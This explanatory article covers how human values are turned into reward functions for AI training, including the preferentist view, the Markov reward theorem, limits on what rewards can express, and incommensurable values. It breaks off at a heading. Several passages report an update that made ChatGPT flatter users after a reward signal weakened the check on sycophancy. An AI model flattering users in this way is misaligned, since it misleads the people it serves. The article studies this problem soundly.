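# Representing human values as a reward function in AI alignment

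## Reward functions, preferences and the preferentist view of alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions. Much of it relies on reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The rule that produces the scores is called the reward function. People rarely hold their values in numerical form, so anyone who trains a system this way needs a method for turning values into numbers. The usual method is to find out which outcomes people prefer and derive the scores from those preferences.

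Suppose a team wants an assistant to be honest and kind, but its training method requires a single score for each answer. A user shows the assistant a business plan that will probably fail. One draft answer bluntly names the fatal flaw, while another praises the user's energy and mentions the flaw so gently that a hopeful reader would miss it. The team scores honesty and kindness separately from 0 to 1 and averages them. The blunt answer gets 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and the gentle one gets 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the gentle answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. If honesty makes up 70% of the total, the blunt answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.55. The weights determine how much kindness a given amount of honesty is worth, even if the team never considered that trade-off.

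Commercial training follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes how the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with several reward signals, and training then makes higher-rated responses more likely. In choosing the signals, the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour.

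### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Researchers describe the learning system as an agent that moves through a series of steps. At each step, the agent is in a state and takes an action. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next answer. The agent chooses its action according to a policy, which usually gives a probability to each possible action in each state. A chatbot's policy is the language model. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

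G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The business plan example can be extended to a conversation with three answers. In the frank version, the user is annoyed by the first answer (reward −1), gets useful advice from the second (2) and leaves with a workable plan after the third (5). With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.85. In a flattering version, the rewards are 2, 1 and −2, and the return is 2 + 0.9 − 1.62 = 1.28, well below that of the frank version. If γ is lowered to 0.5, the returns become 1.25 for the frank version and 2 for the flattering one, so the ranking reverses even though the rewards are the same. The discount factor looks like a technical setting, but it is part of the specification of what the team wants.

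Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the return finite when an interaction could go on forever, and favours reaching a goal sooner. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Using this factor amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step. When the interaction in a training run ends after one scored answer, the return equals the reward and discounting has no effect.

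Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the policy and its environment. Murphy points out that this is an instance of a much older principle from decision theory, maximizing expected utility. This connection brings a theory about what people want into an engineering method for training agents.

### Preferences, utilities and three meanings of "value"

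A preference is a comparison made from somebody's point of view, such as ranking X above Y. *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it by these two features from a matter of fact and from a judgment about a single item, such as "X is good". A person's comparisons form a preference ordering when they cover a whole set of options. To be an ordering in the strict sense, they must meet two conditions. Completeness requires that the person can rank any two options or holds them exactly equal. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.

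When both conditions hold over a finite set of options, we can always number the options so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, which is not enough for reinforcement learning because it has to average over chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with averaging such numbers by comparing two gambles. The first gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first looks better. But if only the order matters, the 5 could just as well be a 10, which would raise the second gamble's average to 5 and make it look better.

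The theory uses preferences between gambles to construct numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To place Bangkok on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, we find the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller considers exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok gets 0.75. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary (on a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok gets 4), but the relative distances are not. A utility function, in the sense that matters for alignment, is a numerical scale of this kind, whose expected value reproduces the person's preference ordering, including preferences between gambles.

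Utilities are derived from preferences. Economists once held the reverse view, that people prefer what gives them more pleasure and that utility is the quantity of that pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat preference as the basic notion. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, then showed how to construct utilities from preferences. Bangkok's utility of 0.75 therefore describes a pattern in the traveller's comparisons, not a feeling.

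The word "value" therefore has three meanings in this literature, and they are not interchangeable:

- Honesty is a moral value, something a person holds to be important and can give reasons for.
- Bangkok's 0.75 is a utility, a position on a scale built from one person's preferences.
- The value function of reinforcement learning is a forecast, the expected return from a given state onward under a given policy.

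In the frank conversation above, the state just after the user bristles has a value of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 (if the rest of the conversation is certain), even though the step that led there earned a reward of −1. This value follows from the rewards, the discount factor, the policy and the way the user responds, and nobody chooses it. "The system learned the user's values" could be meant in any of the three senses, but only in the first would it mean that the system had learned what the user cares about.

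### The four preferentist theses

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the outlook that joins these pieces "preferentist", a term borrowed from the philosophy of welfare, and divides it into four theses.

1. Rational choice theory describes people. Human behaviour comes close to maximizing the satisfaction of preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. When a user picks the gentle answer over the blunt one, the choice is evidence about that function.
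2. Expected utility theory is the norm. To be rational is to maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. Alignment with one person is preference matching. A system is aligned with its principal, the person it acts for, if it acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. Alignment with many people is preference aggregation. The system should do the same for the combined preferences of everyone it answers to.

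Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the outlook, but they describe its theses as a cluster of views and not a unified theory of alignment, and claim only that most approaches assume two or more. Someone can hold one of the theses without holding the others. For example, a psychologist who thinks people choose erratically can still hold that an assistant ought to give its user what the user prefers, and an economist can use rational choice theory to predict consumers and have no opinion about AI.

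According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the main training methods all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well and that optimizing it will produce aligned behaviour. This shared assumption ties the cluster together in practice. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's judgments, to comparisons between outputs, then uses it to train the system. Direct preference optimization uses the same sort of comparisons but adjusts the system without a separate reward model. The assumption also affects how researchers think about failure. They typically describe a system that has learned the wrong goal as having a utility function that differs from the intended one, so the remedy is to bring the two functions closer together.

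The label has since spread, though its meaning varies. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which uses it, found that 82% of the 94 alignment papers it reviewed let preferences stand in for values. In philosophy, the related term "preferentialism" means the view that satisfying individual preferences is the only thing good in itself, a much stronger claim than an engineer needs to train a chatbot on comparisons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower phrase, "preferentist modeling of value", for methods that require preferences to have mathematical properties such as transitivity but don't record where the preferences came from or what justifies them. It contrasts these methods with the newer practice of writing values as text, in constitutions and model specifications, and leaving a language model to interpret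 them. The contrast is less sharp during training. OpenAI's reward signals, for example, have to capture fit with its written specification, among other things, so the text also has to be converted into a score.

### The case for using a reward function

The framework is appealing partly because a utility function can reproduce every one of a person's preferences, provided they meet certain conditions. Working with the function is then as good as working with the preferences. The framework also has a long record outside AI. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call its underlying assumption "wildly successful" for a theoretical presupposition, because modern economics rests on it.

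The fullest practical argument comes from Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. Games come with a score, but tasks such as answering email or running a business do not, and the user's understanding of the goal is largely implicit. Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy to maximize it, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

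Separating the reward model from the policy has several benefits. Someone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimizing for without having to guess from its behaviour. When the agent misbehaves, researchers can test the reward model and the policy separately to find which was at fault. The user does not have to judge every action, which matters because an agent can need weeks of play to master a single Atari game. Researchers can also switch to a better learning algorithm without changing the objective.

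OpenAI's post-mortem gives some idea of how useful the first two benefits are. The company could identify a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as a likely contributor to the flattery. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. The fault would have been harder to locate if the model had been trained on a single, undivided set of example conversations. However, OpenAI made the diagnosis only after release, and the results of both the automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good.

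Leike and colleagues also assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Reviewing a research paper, for example, is easier than writing one. If so, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. The user judges whether the result was good, and the learning algorithm identifies which steps contributed to it. Demonstrations are less useful here because the user has to know how to do the task nearly as well as it can be done. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no answer may be as hard to check as to produce, although asking for an explanation with the answer usually makes checking easier than producing.

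Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and suppose H is not empty. For the assistant, H contains every conversation in which it was both honest and kind. Define a reward that is positive every few steps if the history so far belongs to H, and zero otherwise. Any policy that is optimal for this reward will behave acceptably with probability 1. The argument is sound and quite general, because it doesn't depend on what honesty or kindness consist of. But it solves none of the practical problems, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model has to be able to represent that function, learn it from a practical amount of feedback and apply it correctly to new cases, and the agent's behaviour has to come close enough to the optimum.

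They also limit their scope to a user's intentions for a task, which are narrower than human values at large, and consider one agent with one user. They set aside, as important but separate, the questions of whose preferences should count and how to trade off one person's preferences against another's. They hold that the method is neutral between ethical outlooks so long as people can supply enough feedback.

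### The steps from values to a trained system

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarizes the standard procedure by saying that researchers treat preferences as a target to infer from behaviour or feedback, and then optimize for them. For the team with the honest and kind assistant, the procedure involves more steps than this summary includes.

The team first has to replace its values with a preference ordering. It must assume that a ranking of possible conversations captures what it meant by honesty and kindness, that any two conversations can be ranked against each other, and that the ranking doesn't change from one occasion to the next. It then has to turn the ranking into a reward by assigning numbers to single steps so that the totals put whole conversations in the same order. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that one can think of every goal as maximizing expected cumulative reward,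 amounts to a claim that this is always possible.

Nobody can write out a full preference ranking, so developers have to estimate it from evidence. They can infer preferences from people's behavior, which requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions, including mistakes. Or they can show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the replies. With more than one rater, producing a single score also requires some way to resolve disagreements.

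In the final step, a training algorithm adjusts the policy until the learned score is high. The choice of algorithm also limits the form the reward can take. The score is the algorithm's only information about what the team wants, so an error made at any earlier step affects the assistant's training.

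## What goals must be like for a reward function to express them

A team that has ranked every possible conversation still needs a reward for each step, and for some rankings no such reward exists. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is the optimistic view that maximizing expected cumulative reward can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Reinforcement learning researchers long treated this as a background assumption. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a mathematical question and answered it with five conditions that a goal must meet for a reward function to express it.

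### Two claims about reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the bolder claim that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent that pursues a simple reward in a rich enough world will acquire perception, language and social intelligence because they help it get more reward.

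Sutton's hypothesis concerns which goals a number can express, while "reward is enough" concerns which abilities an agent develops by learning to maximize one. Either could be true without the other. Training on one score might produce an extremely capable agent even if no score expresses what we mean by justice, and a score might exist for every goal even if maximizing scores were a poor way to produce intelligence. But Bowling and colleagues point out that if we accept John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, Sutton's hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

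Most early criticism targeted the bolder claim. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), an essay published within two months, calls it so vague that it means almost nothing, and says that Silver and colleagues repeat the thesis instead of giving evidence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximization explains knowledge, language or imitation. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept reward maximization but object to the reward being a single number. Only this last objection matters much for representing human values, because it also applies to Sutton's hypothesis.

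### Four axioms for a utility function

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference ordering over histories and over gambles between histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done. Their first four conditions on goals come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the first two of these are the standard requirements for a preference ordering.

1. Completeness. Someone who would be just as happy with an apple as with a banana can still compare them, and so meets this condition. Someone who can find no way to compare a job near an ailing parent with a better job abroad does not, because having no view is different from holding the two equal.
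2. Transitivity. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice must prefer tea to juice. If they preferred juice to tea, their preferences would run in a circle and they would have no favourite drink.
3. Independence. Mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which is better. Suppose you would rather win a cinema ticket than a book token. Two raffles each give a 10% chance of one of these prizes and otherwise the same box of chocolates. You must then prefer the raffle with the cinema ticket, and you must go on preferring it if the chance of winning changes equally in both.
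4. Continuity. Between a better and a worse option there is always a break-even gamble. A commuter prefers cycling to walking, and prefers either to a serious crash. There must be some risk of a crash, perhaps one in 100,000, at which cycling is exactly as good as walking. A commuter who would accept no risk at all to save twenty minutes breaks this condition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if they have a utility function u, a scale like the traveller's for Cardiff and Bangkok.

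### The fifth axiom and the Markov reward theorem

This utility function scores a whole history at once. Training usually relies on a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The four axioms don't guarantee that such a reward exists. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth, temporal γ-indifference, about what happens to a preference when the same step comes before both options.

To state it, they need to express how strong a preference is without assuming numbers, which they can do with gambles. Suppose A beats B by as much as C beats D. In terms of utility, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), so u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C). A person with these preferences will be indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. We can use a weighted coin in the same way to express that A beats B by half as much as C beats D, or by any other multiple.

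Let t be a single step and t·A the history in which t happens first and A follows. The fifth axiom requires the preference for t·A over t·B to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Suppose the step is a forty-minute drive and the continuations are a concert and a film. The drive may weaken someone's preference for the concert, since both now come later, but it must weaken the preference between any other two evenings in the same proportion, and it must never reverse a preference. Someone who prefers the concert when both are next door but the film when both require the drive violates the axiom.

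When γ(t) is 1, delay makes no difference. If a coin toss decides between two evenings, and one of them has to begin with the drive, the person must not care which one does, even if they greatly prefer one evening to the other.

Bowling and colleagues then proved the Markov reward theorem. Preferences meet all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a discount γ exist for which the empty history has utility 0 and every longer history obeys

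u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. For the frank conversation about the business plan, working backwards from the last answer gives utilities of 5, then 6.5, then 4.85, the same return as before.

The core of the proof applies the fifth axiom to a history h and the empty history, whose utility is 0. The difference in utility between t·h and t must be γ(t) times the difference between h and the empty history, so u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t)u(h). Calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the formula. Conversely, any reward that obeys the formula produces preferences that satisfy all five axioms.

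The person's preferences determine the discount, which can differ from step to step. Rewards have an arbitrary unit, as utilities do, but their zero point is not arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward can change the goal, because it favors longer histories.

The theorem depends on how we interpret Sutton's sentence. Bowling and colleagues assume that goals are preferences about histories, and that one policy is better than another if, from some point on, we always prefer the histories it produces. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes reward as the syntax of a goal and a preference ordering as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing in isolation, and two different reward functions have the same meaning if they refer to the same ordering. We can then ask which preference orderings a given type of reward can express.

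### A goal that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple goals that Markov rewards cannot express. An example of the same kind is an assistant writing a long document in which headings and paragraphs alternate whatever it does. In each of these two states, it can use British spelling (a) or American spelling (b). There are four policies: aa is British throughout, bb is American throughout, ab has British headings and American paragraphs, and ba has the reverse. Either spelling is fine if the document uses it throughout, so the acceptable policies are aa and bb.

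A Markov reward scores each heading without regard to the paragraph before it. The headings therefore add a fixed amount to the return, H(a) or H(b), and the paragraphs add P(a) or P(b), with the discounting already included. The returns of the four policies are

- V(aa) = H(a) + P(a)
- V(bb) = H(b) + P(b)
- V(ab) = H(a) + P(b)
- V(ba) = H(b) + P(a)

Adding the first pair gives the same total as adding the second pair:

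V(aa) + V(bb) = V(ab) + V(ba).

If both consistent policies had higher returns than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. The argument works even if the two consistent policies aren't equally good. The team can reward British spelling everywhere, which makes aa the best policy, but then bb comes last, below both mixed policies.

Abel and colleagues give a version in which the agent should take opposite actions in the two states, and the algebra is the same once we swap the action labels in one state. They also describe an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To see how common such goals are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without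 one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The failures therefore go beyond a few contrived cases, though goals drawn at random are probably a poor guide to the goals people have.

The problem is smaller if the team is willing to name one policy as its goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that a Markov reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They don't think this is enough, because training rarely finds the best policy in complex environments. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. For example, a reward that makes British spelling optimal would lead a half-trained assistant to write a mixed document rather than a consistently American one.

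Abel and colleagues offer a practical test of whether a reward function can express a task in a small environment that the designer fully understands. Given a description of the environment, their algorithm turns the task into linear inequalities and, in polynomial time, either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They also prove that even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them.

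### What memory can repair, and what it costs

The spelling example breaks the fifth axiom. A British paragraph is better than an American one after a British heading, but worse after an American heading. Changing the first step reverses the preference about what follows, which no value of γ(t) between 0 and 1 allows.

The other four axioms can still hold, and Bowling and colleagues show that they are sufficient if the reward may depend on the whole history. Define the reward for a step t after a history h as the amount by which it raises utility:

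r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

These increases add up to the utility of the complete history, because the intermediate terms cancel. The reward hypothesis is then trivially true for any goal that has a utility function. If the document's utility is the number of times an item's spelling matches the previous item's, the reward is 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch, and both consistent policies earn the highest total reward.

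In general, calculating such a reward requires remembering everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues warn that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do this. Learning also becomes harder, because an agent that treats each sequence of actions as a new situation will hardly ever see the same one twice. With two possible actions at each step, there are more than a million sequences after 20 steps.

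Most goals need far less memory than that. The spelling rule requires remembering only which spelling came last, so the reward is Markov again if the agent's state includes that fact. Reward machines apply the same idea to longer tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes them as supplying just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov. In its example, an agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and carry it to a market, in that order. The machine is a small diagram of stages. It moves to a new stage when the agent finds equipment and again when it finds ore. At the market, it gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, and nothing if the agent didn't follow the order.

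The added stages multiply the size of the learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses a simulated office with 165 positions, where a robot must visit one room, then a second, then return to its starting point. The task has three stages before completion, so the 165 positions become 495 combinations of position and stage. The standard method keeps a separate table of estimated returns for each stage. It can partly offset the increase in size by updating every table after each move, because it can calculate the reward the same move would have earned at each of the other stages.

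The greater difficulty may be the human labour required. An ordinary reward machine responds to events such as "equipment found", so somebody has to write a function that detects those events in each environment. Krug and Neider avoid this with machines that read the raw state through logical formulas, and their algorithm can also infer a machine from experience. Noisy rewards are another difficulty. Corazza and colleagues explain that when rewards vary at random, earlier methods for inferring a machine either find none that fits or build an enormous one that encodes the noise. Their method allows for random rewards but needs a bound, set in advance, on how widely they can vary. Scores based on human ratings are also noisy, and the designer isn't given such a bound for them.

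### Risk and the Allais paradox

Memory also lets a reward function express ordinary caution. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but many people would choose the safe option. Utility theory can represent that preference by applying a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The safe policy then scores 2.24, while the gamble averages 1.66.

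A Markov reward can't make this adjustment, because the right choice depends on what the agent already has. An agent that starts with 100 and uses the same square-root rule should take the gamble, which scores 10.27 against 10.25 for the safe option. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces any of the standard risk-averse utilities for all possible histories. Any Markov reward that preserves the order of histories can change the return only by rescaling it and adding a constant. The fifth axiom is again the one that fails, and an agent that tracks its running total can have a suitable reward.

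Other attitudes to risk conflict with independence, and more memory of this sort does not help. The best-known case is a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

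No utility function for money fits both answers. In the first choice, both options contain an 89% chance of $1 million. Removing it leaves 0.11 × u($1 million) against 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing). In the second choice, both options contain an 89% chance of nothing, and removing it leaves the same comparison. Under any utility function, someone who prefers the $1 million option in one choice must therefore prefer it in the other.

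There are two ways to defend the reward hypothesis here. One is to call the usual answers a mistake. Bowling and colleagues respond similarly to the evidence on human irrationality, by separating people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. The other is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a different history from ending up with nothing after choosing between two long shots, and it could have a lower utility. This preserves the independence axiom, but the reward must then depend on regret as well as money, and the designer has to decide how much regret should count.

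### Several objectives and survival limits

Silver and colleagues argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums leave out some reasonable compromises. In the example of the honest and kind assistant, the blunt answer scored 0.9 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, and the gentle one scored 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose a third draft scores 0.6 and 0.55. A team that wants neither quality to fall too low would choose it, since its lower score is the highest of the three. But no weighting selects it, because the blunt answer beats it if honesty gets more than about 45% of the weight, and the gentle one beats it if honesty gets less than about 64%.

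This objection is sound against weighted sums, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The team could score each answer by the lower of its two grades, and the reward would still be a single number. A scalar reward can fail when the team cares about averages over many conversations. Suppose the team wants to maximize the lower of average honesty and average kindness. A policy that is always honest and never kind scores 0, as does one that is always kind and never honest. Choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of one half on both, so the mixture scores higher than either policy. The independence axiom doesn't allow a mixture to be better than both of the policies it combines. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that when a goal ranks policies by their expected returns on several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the goal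 is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

Strict priorities are another problem. If a team wants safety to come first, with usefulness only breaking ties, then no gain in usefulness makes up for any increase in the chance of harm. There is therefore no break-even gamble, and continuity fails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on an older result that preferences without continuity still have a utility made up of several numbers in order of priority. It identifies a condition under which an agent needs a reward of two numbers, and shows that the best policies then keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single-number reward.

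Vamplew and colleagues would keep objectives separate even where one number is enough. An agent that receives separate rewards for honesty and kindness can learn about both and adapt quickly when its user's priorities change, whereas an agent that has only received their total has to learn again. They also argue that animals have several drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, which no single signal could combine.

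In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) concede that having many drives doesn't defeat the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them, and the state can include the situation if their importance depends on it. They argue instead from the form that drives take. Body temperature and acidity have lethal limits, so an animal needs to keep them within bounds and gains nothing by maximizing them. They conclude that survival limits constrain behaviour rather than act as terms in a sum.

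Suppose an animal must keep its daily risk of death at or below 4%. An open field offers 10 units of food at a risk of 8%, a hedge offers 4 units at 2%, and staying in the burrow offers no food and no risk. The animal prefers the hedge to the field, because the field exceeds the limit. Now suppose each option becomes an equal chance of going there or staying in the burrow. The field then gives an average of 5 units at a risk of 4%, which is within the limit, and the hedge gives 2 units at 1%. The animal now prefers the field, which violates independence.

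The best plan is to visit the field one day in three and the hedge on the others, for an average of 6 units of food at exactly 4% risk. A scalar reward cannot single out this plan. If it subtracts 1 unit of food for each percentage point of risk, the field and the hedge both score 2, and so does every mixture of them, including going to the field every day. With a larger penalty the hedge scores higher, and with a smaller one the field does. Hamidi and Deacon note that maximizing an expected reward never requires an agent to randomize, but a constrained goal sometimes does.

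The strength of this argument depends on whether the limit is itself a goal. An animal that wanted to live long and eat well would have a utility for each combination of food and survival, and would have no use for a fixed 4% limit. Such limits are more convincing when they are imposed from outside, as with a legal cap on a factory's average emissions.

### Which limits belong to reward as such

Returns are numbers, which can always be put in order, and this gives completeness and transitivity. Averaging returns over chance gives independence. Because returns are finite, a small enough chance of a bad outcome can always be outweighed, which gives continuity. These four restrictions apply to any goal that an agent pursues by maximizing the expected value of one number, even if that number depends on the entire history. Only temporal γ-indifference comes from the further requirement that the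 reward ignore the past.

The five axioms don't cover one restriction, which applies to goals about what an agent could do. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A history records only what the agent did, not whether it could have returned. In any one environment that the designer knows well, an ordinary reward can penalize every state from which the agent can't return, but no single reward does this in all environments. Instructions like this matter for safety because they require an agent to avoid irreversible side effects in places its designers haven't mapped.

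| Goal | Condition it breaks | Can added memory repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same spelling throughout | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, by remembering the last spelling |
| Be cautious about the total earned | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes, by keeping a running total |
| Choose as most people do in the Allais paradox | Independence | Only if regret counts as part of the outcome |
| Keep average risk below a fixed limit | Independence and continuity | No |
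| Put safety before any amount of usefulness | Continuity | No, it needs at least two numbers |
| Respect values that cannot be compared | Completeness | No |
| Always be able to go back | None of the five, since it is not a preference about histories | No, unless the designer knows the environment |

Researchers draw different lessons from these limits. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function, arguing in part that maximizing reward makes an agent's plans impossible to interpret. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma of their field, after its focus on environments at the expense of agents and its treatment of learning as a search for a final solution. They would abandon the first two but keep the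 third for the goals it fits. They argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward is forcing the goal to obey the five axioms and should know what that excludes. They add that preferences are only one way to describe goals.

A chatbot's state includes the whole conversation, so the reward for its latest answer can depend on everything said before it. The fifth axiom therefore rules out few goals within a conversation, although someone still has to judge long conversations well enough to score them. The other four axioms apply in full, and completeness is the hardest to defend when the options involve honesty, kindness or justice.

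## Values that cannot be ranked on one scale

A person's preferences are incomplete if they can know everything relevant about two options and still find neither better, without finding them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces an argument for such cases back to the 1950s. If these cases exist, a reward function that ranks every pair of outcomes includes judgments that people never made.

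### Two careers and a pay rise

The usual example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and after much thought she judges neither better than the other. The two careers are not equal either. If they were, raising the law firm's offer by £1,000 a year would make law the better choice. But she finds that the better-paid law career still isn't better than music, although it is certainly better than the same law career without the raise.

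The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Call the law career L, the music career M and the better-paid law career L+. The woman makes three judgments:

- Neither L nor M is better than the other.
- L+ is better than L.
- L+ is not better than M.

No assignment of one number to each career fits all three judgments. The first judgment requires u(L) = u(M), because if the numbers differed, one career would rank above the other. The second requires u(L+) > u(L), so u(L+) > u(M). This ranks L+ above music, which contradicts the third judgment.

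Adding a margin of tolerance doesn't help. Suppose we score L and music at 10 and L+ at 10.1, and count an option as better only if it leads by more than 1. L+ no longer counts as better than music, but it no longer counts as better than L either, although it is the same job with more money and clearly better.

### Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity

According to Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, most philosophers who work on the subject agree that choices like the woman's are hard in themselves, though a minority attribute all the difficulty to ignorance. On the minority view, she could rank the careers if she had enough information. Wang responds with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. Even if the student could forecast exactly how much he would contribute to the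 war and how much his mother would suffer, he still wouldn't know how to weigh one against the other.

John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness instead. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and "better than" may have borderline cases of the same kind. It would then be neither true nor false that law is the better career. If the difficulty is ignorance, there is a correct number for a reward function to assign, and more data might help us find it. If it is vagueness, several numbers fit the facts equally well, and no amount of data will narrow them to one.

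Philosophers have not settled on terms for these cases. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, complains that they have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". In the encyclopedia's usage, two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. They are incomparable when no positive comparison holds between them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that incommensurable options can still be comparable, because there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

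Chang argues for the fourth relation by comparing Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a thoroughly bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. If a small change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. *Parity and Comparability* (2016) objects that the principle about small changes leaves so little room for incomparability that Chang may be assuming what she set out to prove.

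For Chang, a person can have good reason to choose either of two options on a par, but reasons cannot justify a choice between incomparable ones. A system that learns from people's comparisons would not need to distinguish the two cases and could treat both as gaps in the ranking. People's answers to the small-improvement test would look the same in both, since slightly improving one option need not make it better than the other.

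### From "no common measure" to "no utility function"

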